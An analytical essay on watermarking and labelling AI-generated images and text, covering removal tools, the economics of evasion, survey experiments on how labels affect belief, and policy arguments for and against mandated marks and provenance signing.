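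In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI content while leaving the invisible SynthID mark in place (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Someone who wants a clean picture for a poster therefore no longer needs an outside program that might strip both marks. But readers then see no sign that the content is AI-generated unless software checks for the hidden mark and alerts them.

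### Casual removers

Price is hardly an obstacle for casual users who want to remove a watermark. *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude's AI Text Watermark* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that by 19 August 2026 the most popular tool for removing Claude's text watermark had thousands of forks, copies that other developers can change and republish. Deleting the original tool would not have removed these copies. Sabrina Ramonov, who teaches people to use AI, put a free remover on a web page, so its users didn't have to install anything. She told her followers that watermarks "punish normal users, not bad actors", according to The Next Web.

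Nobody seems to have published the share of marked outputs from which people remove the mark before passing them on, which is the number that matters most here. A provider that keeps fingerprints of its pictures could estimate this share by finding copies online and counting how many had lost the mark, though it would have to separate deliberate removal from damage done by platforms.

Thibaud Gloaguen, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, told Business Insider that there will always be ways to remove a text watermark, such as rewording the whole passage. A student who does that by hand loses much of the time the AI saved. A second AI model can do it in seconds, but if that model also marks its output, the new text will carry its watermark instead of the first one.

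Gleichauf and Geer (2024), in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, apply the computer security rule that a defence should never fail silently. Watermarks break this rule, because the provider gets no warning when a text loses its mark. But removal tools can also fail silently, so a mark can still expose some people who tried to remove it, at least until they can get a reliable detector to check whether the mark is gone.

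### Determined evaders

Good figures on which generators serious offenders use are hard to find. The argument that marks won't stop them is based mostly on their incentives and the tools available to them, and varies by offence.

A fraudster who fakes a relative's voice or a manager's face needs to fool the victim for a few minutes. The victim is unlikely to run a detector during the call, so even a marked fake may succeed. A mark would help only if the phone or video service checked for it automatically. Even then, the fraudster could use a generator that doesn't add one.

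A government running an influence operation can build its own model or alter a public one. Gleichauf and Geer point out that no mandate can force such a government to take part, and they expect states to also try to forge their enemies' marks. Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024) that the more the public trusts marks, the more propagandists gain by evading or forging them.

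Sexual deepfakes are different because, as Lisinska and Castro (2024) note in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, a deepfake made to embarrass or harass someone can do so even if most viewers know that AI made it. Many sexual deepfakes are also made by altering a real photograph with an app such as Nudify. The Council on Foreign Relations piece found relatively little evidence that watermarks work well in models that add to an existing image. A surviving mark could still help investigators identify the service that made the picture.

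### When a higher cost deters people

Supporters of marking often reply that a mark doesn't have to be unbreakable as long as it makes deception more expensive. That is right for some people. Roughly, a person will evade a mark if

gain per output > (one-off cost ÷ number of outputs) + cost per output

and they will choose whichever method of evasion is cheapest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unmarked picture is worth $20 to its maker. Removing a watermark takes $5 worth of effort per picture. Setting up an unmarked model at home takes $400 worth of effort, after which pictures cost almost nothing.

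Someone who wants a single picture will spend $5 to remove the watermark. A fraud ring that wants 1,000 pictures will set up its own model instead, at 40 cents a picture. If the provider makes its watermark ten times as expensive to remove, the person with one picture gives up because the picture isn't worth $50, but the ring still pays 40 cents a picture because it doesn't use the provider's model.

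Better watermarks therefore deter people who have little to gain and few pictures to make, much as Macrovision probably deterred households that could rent a film again for a few dollars. Once removal costs more than switching to an unmarked generator, further improvements have no effect on anyone willing to switch. The $400 barrier to switching may also disappear. If somebody hosts an unmarked model online in a country that doesn't enforce marking, people who only remove marks casually can use it too.

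The Council on Foreign Relations piece reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It expects marking to add friction for the average user and probably reduce the volume of manipulative content, but calls it "only a minimal deterrent for sophisticated adversaries".

### What a missing mark tells a reader

Reducing the amount of unmarked AI content can leave readers no safer. In this example, whose starting numbers are invented, 2,000 of 10,000 online images are AI-made, and 100 of those are deceptive. Detectors read marks on 60% of the 1,900 harmless AI images and 5% of the deceptive ones, and they raise no false alarms.

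| | All images | Mark read | No mark read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Harmless AI images | 1,900 | 1,140 | 760 |
| Deceptive AI images | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,145 | 8,855 |

Before marking, 20% of the images a reader might see were AI-made. Among the 8,855 unmarked images, 9.7% are AI-made (855 ÷ 8,855). But the deceptive share has risen from 1% to 1.07% (95 ÷ 8,855), because marking removed many harmless images from the unmarked group and hardly any deceptive ones.

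A missing mark gives readers some evidence that AI didn't make a picture, but almost none about whether somebody is trying to fool them. If anything, an unmarked picture is slightly more likely to be deceptive than the average picture. Readers who relax because a picture has no mark will therefore fall for more fakes than they did before marking began. Treating the mark as a warning is no better, since only 0.4% of the marked images are deceptive.

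The result depends heavily on the 5%. The deceptive share of unmarked images falls only if detectors catch a larger percentage of deceptive images than of all images, which is about 11.5% in this example. Many people who post fake images of a flood or an arrest for attention may never think about marks. If such people made half of the 100 deceptive images, and detectors read marks on 60% of that half and none of the other, 70 would remain unmarked and the deceptive share would fall to 0.8%. The protection marking gives readers therefore depends on how many deceivers are careless, and nobody has good data on that.

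### What labels do to belief and sharing

A mark helps a reader only if it leads to a label and the label changes what the reader thinks. Several groups have tested this in survey experiments.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with an AI image that fact-checkers or journalists had already called misleading, some with a label and some without. Labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A drop of 0.25 puts the average viewer at about the 40th percentile of the unlabelled group. Labels also lowered the stated intention to share the post, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

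How much a label lowered belief depended on its wording. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14, while "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label saying both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. In both experiments, labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. A provenance mark supports only the plain wording, because it records where an image came from, not whether it is misleading.

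Every image in that study was misleading, so it couldn't measure how labels affect honest posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* with 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the EU. Each participant judged 24 posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and real or AI-made image. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw every AI image labelled, and a third group saw the wrong labelling on a third of the posts.

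Participants correctly judged false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. They seem to have taken "AI-generated" to mean "false" and no label to mean "true". Even so, about three quarters of them wanted such labels on real platforms.

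#### Trust in unlabelled images

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether labelling some AI images makes the unlabelled images seem genuine. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI images. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images, chosen at random, had labels. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

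An "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations. After people had seen a label, their ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.057, about a fifth as much. The rise was clear for real photographs, where more trust is welcome, but too small to be statistically significant for unlabelled AI images.

These results also allow a rough calculation for the 100 deceptive images in the example. On the study's scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.091, and seeing labels elsewhere raised it by 0.019. With 5 deceptive images labelled and 95 unlabelled, the total changes by

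(95 × 0.019) − (5 × 0.091) ≈ +1.4

so the deceptive images as a group seem slightly more genuine than before. Labels would have to reach about 17 of the 100 to cancel this out. Using the smaller and uncertain estimate for unlabelled AI images alone, 0.011, the number falls to about 11. Either way, labelling 5% of the deceptive images doesn't help.

Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also lowered belief in true claims and willingness to share them. *It Works When It Works* found a total effect close to zero on unlabelled AI images. Seeing labels made later unlabelled images seem more authentic, but it also made people more sceptical in general, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

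Explaining the system to readers may not help much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which warnings on some items made the others seem more credible, even after researchers had explained the labelling policy.

#### Labels on text

The results for text are more mixed. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The messages shifted people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference. This makes sense because an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph persuades as evidence that something happened, so its origin matters.

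*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made UK adults think an article less accurate but had limited other effects. Lin and Zhang's result is more worrying. Among 433 people who read short science texts, disclosing AI use made correct information less credible and false information more credible. This was a single experiment, and it needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

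All of these studies surveyed people shortly after they saw a label. None shows what happens after months of seeing labels, when people may have learned what the labels mean or stopped noticing them.

### Whether to require an imperfect mark

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that marking will stop determined evaders. They disagree about whether it is worth requiring anyway.

Gleichauf and Geer advised governments in February 2024 not to make choices about AI safety mechanisms that would be hard to reverse. They wrote that nobody had set out clearly whom watermarks were supposed to stop, and that security measures often cost more to build than to defeat. But they thought estimates of the probability that AI wrote a text might suit education, where they considered the stakes lower. This seems too relaxed, because a student falsely accused of cheating can lose a degree, and students have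 a strong reason to remove marks.

Lisinska and Castro oppose mandates outright. They want governments to encourage voluntary provenance records for all content and pass laws against specific harms, such as fake sexual images and deceptive political advertising. Their objection that labels draw the wrong distinction has good experimental support, since readers seem to confuse "AI-made" with "untrue". But a voluntary scheme would leave much of the ordinary output that a mandate reaches most easily unmarked, as happened before the law required marking.

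Edwards expects watermarks to survive in everyday use but doubts that labelling duties are worth much. She writes that ordinary people will accept automatic marks, while the unscrupulous will evade them and people who object on principle will find services that don't add them. She compares this to the "hopeless history" of laws requiring senders to label spam. The comparison fits determined evaders well but everyone else less well, because spam laws relied on the spammer to add the label, while an AI provider adds the mark before the user receives the output.

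Edwards also worries that platforms might one day treat a mark, or the lack of one, as grounds for removing a post. She cites a 2026 UK parliamentary briefing that found no major platform was filtering by watermark yet. In the example above, a platform that deleted every marked image would delete 1,140 harmless images and 5 deceptive ones, a ratio of 228 to 1.

Bontcheva and colleagues, who drafted the Code, rely on layers of marking, which work well against accidental loss. If metadata survives a certain kind of sharing 70% of the time and a watermark survives 80%, and the two fail independently, at least one survives 94% of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.2). Deliberate evasion breaks the assumption of independence, because one tool can attack both layers in the same run. Someone who uses an unmarked generator avoids both. The EU's AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, which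 partly addresses Gleichauf and Geer's warning about choices that are hard to reverse.

The best reason to mandate marking is that it lets software easily recognise the large, harmless majority of AI output. Protecting the public from deception is a much weaker reason on present evidence, and a government that presents marking to voters as protection could do harm by encouraging them to trust unmarked content. The Council on Foreign Relations piece sensibly considers marking worth pursuing alongside other ways of detecting AI content and laws against the worst uses.

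### Keeping AI output out of training data

Some uses of marks don't require them to resist attack. AI developers collect huge amounts of text and pictures from the internet and have good reason to leave out what other models produced, because a model trained repeatedly on AI output can get worse (known as model collapse).

In the example, a developer that discards marked images from its training data roughly halves the AI-made share, from 20% to 9.7%. For this purpose, the 95 deceptive images that slip through matter no more than any other AI images that do. False alarms also do little harm. If a detector wrongly flags one real photograph in a thousand, the developer loses 8 of 8,000. Hardly anyone has a reason to strip a mark just to get a picture into training data.

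The difficulty is that a developer would need to check billions of items, while providers limit who can use their detectors and how often. Each company can easily screen out its own output but would need agreements with its competitors to screen out theirs. Short texts and source code will mostly get through regardless. Published measurements of how well such filtering works in practice are hard to find.

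### Proving that a photograph is genuine

Several critics would rather mark what is real. Muffett argues for attaching proof to authentic things instead of requiring labels on fakes, because there are so many more fakes. He adds that social media feeds are full of cropped screenshots from other sites, which break the chain of signed records. A label on a fake will soon get lost as the fake spreads, but a reader can check an authentic original when it matters.

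A stronger argument than the number of fakes is that photographers want to keep their signatures, while an attacker gains little by stripping one, since an unsigned photograph is merely unverified. Lisinska and Castro similarly argue that losing the label on safe content does much less damage than losing the label on a harmful fake, which can put people at risk. Attackers do gain by forging a signature, as the trouble with Nikon's camera showed.

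News outlets could use help showing that their photographs are real. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many believed that even the real photograph was AI-made. People who thought an image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and to rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was real. This gap is between people who already held different beliefs, so distrust of the outlet may explain part of it. Labels did little to correct the mistaken beliefs.

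Marking genuine content might also reduce the false confidence that partial labelling creates. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with news headlines, in which adding "Verified" labels to some true stories removed the extra trust people had given to unlabelled ones. They suggest testing a "Human-made" label in the same way. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention that YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when the video's signed metadata supports this.

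For years, though, most real photographs will have no signature. Suppose that 5% of the 8,000 real photographs in the example are signed. A reader can then be fairly sure how those 400 were made, but the AI-made share of the other 9,600 images is 20.8%, barely above the original 20%. If readers come to distrust unsigned pictures, they will doubt real ones taken by people with old phones and by witnesses who removed the metadata to stay safe.

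A signature also doesn't verify the caption. Someone can post a real, correctly signed photograph of a riot with the wrong city or year. Höltervennhoff and colleagues took their examples of false claims with real photographs from fact-checking sites, and those were the false claims people became more likely to believe once AI labels appeared.
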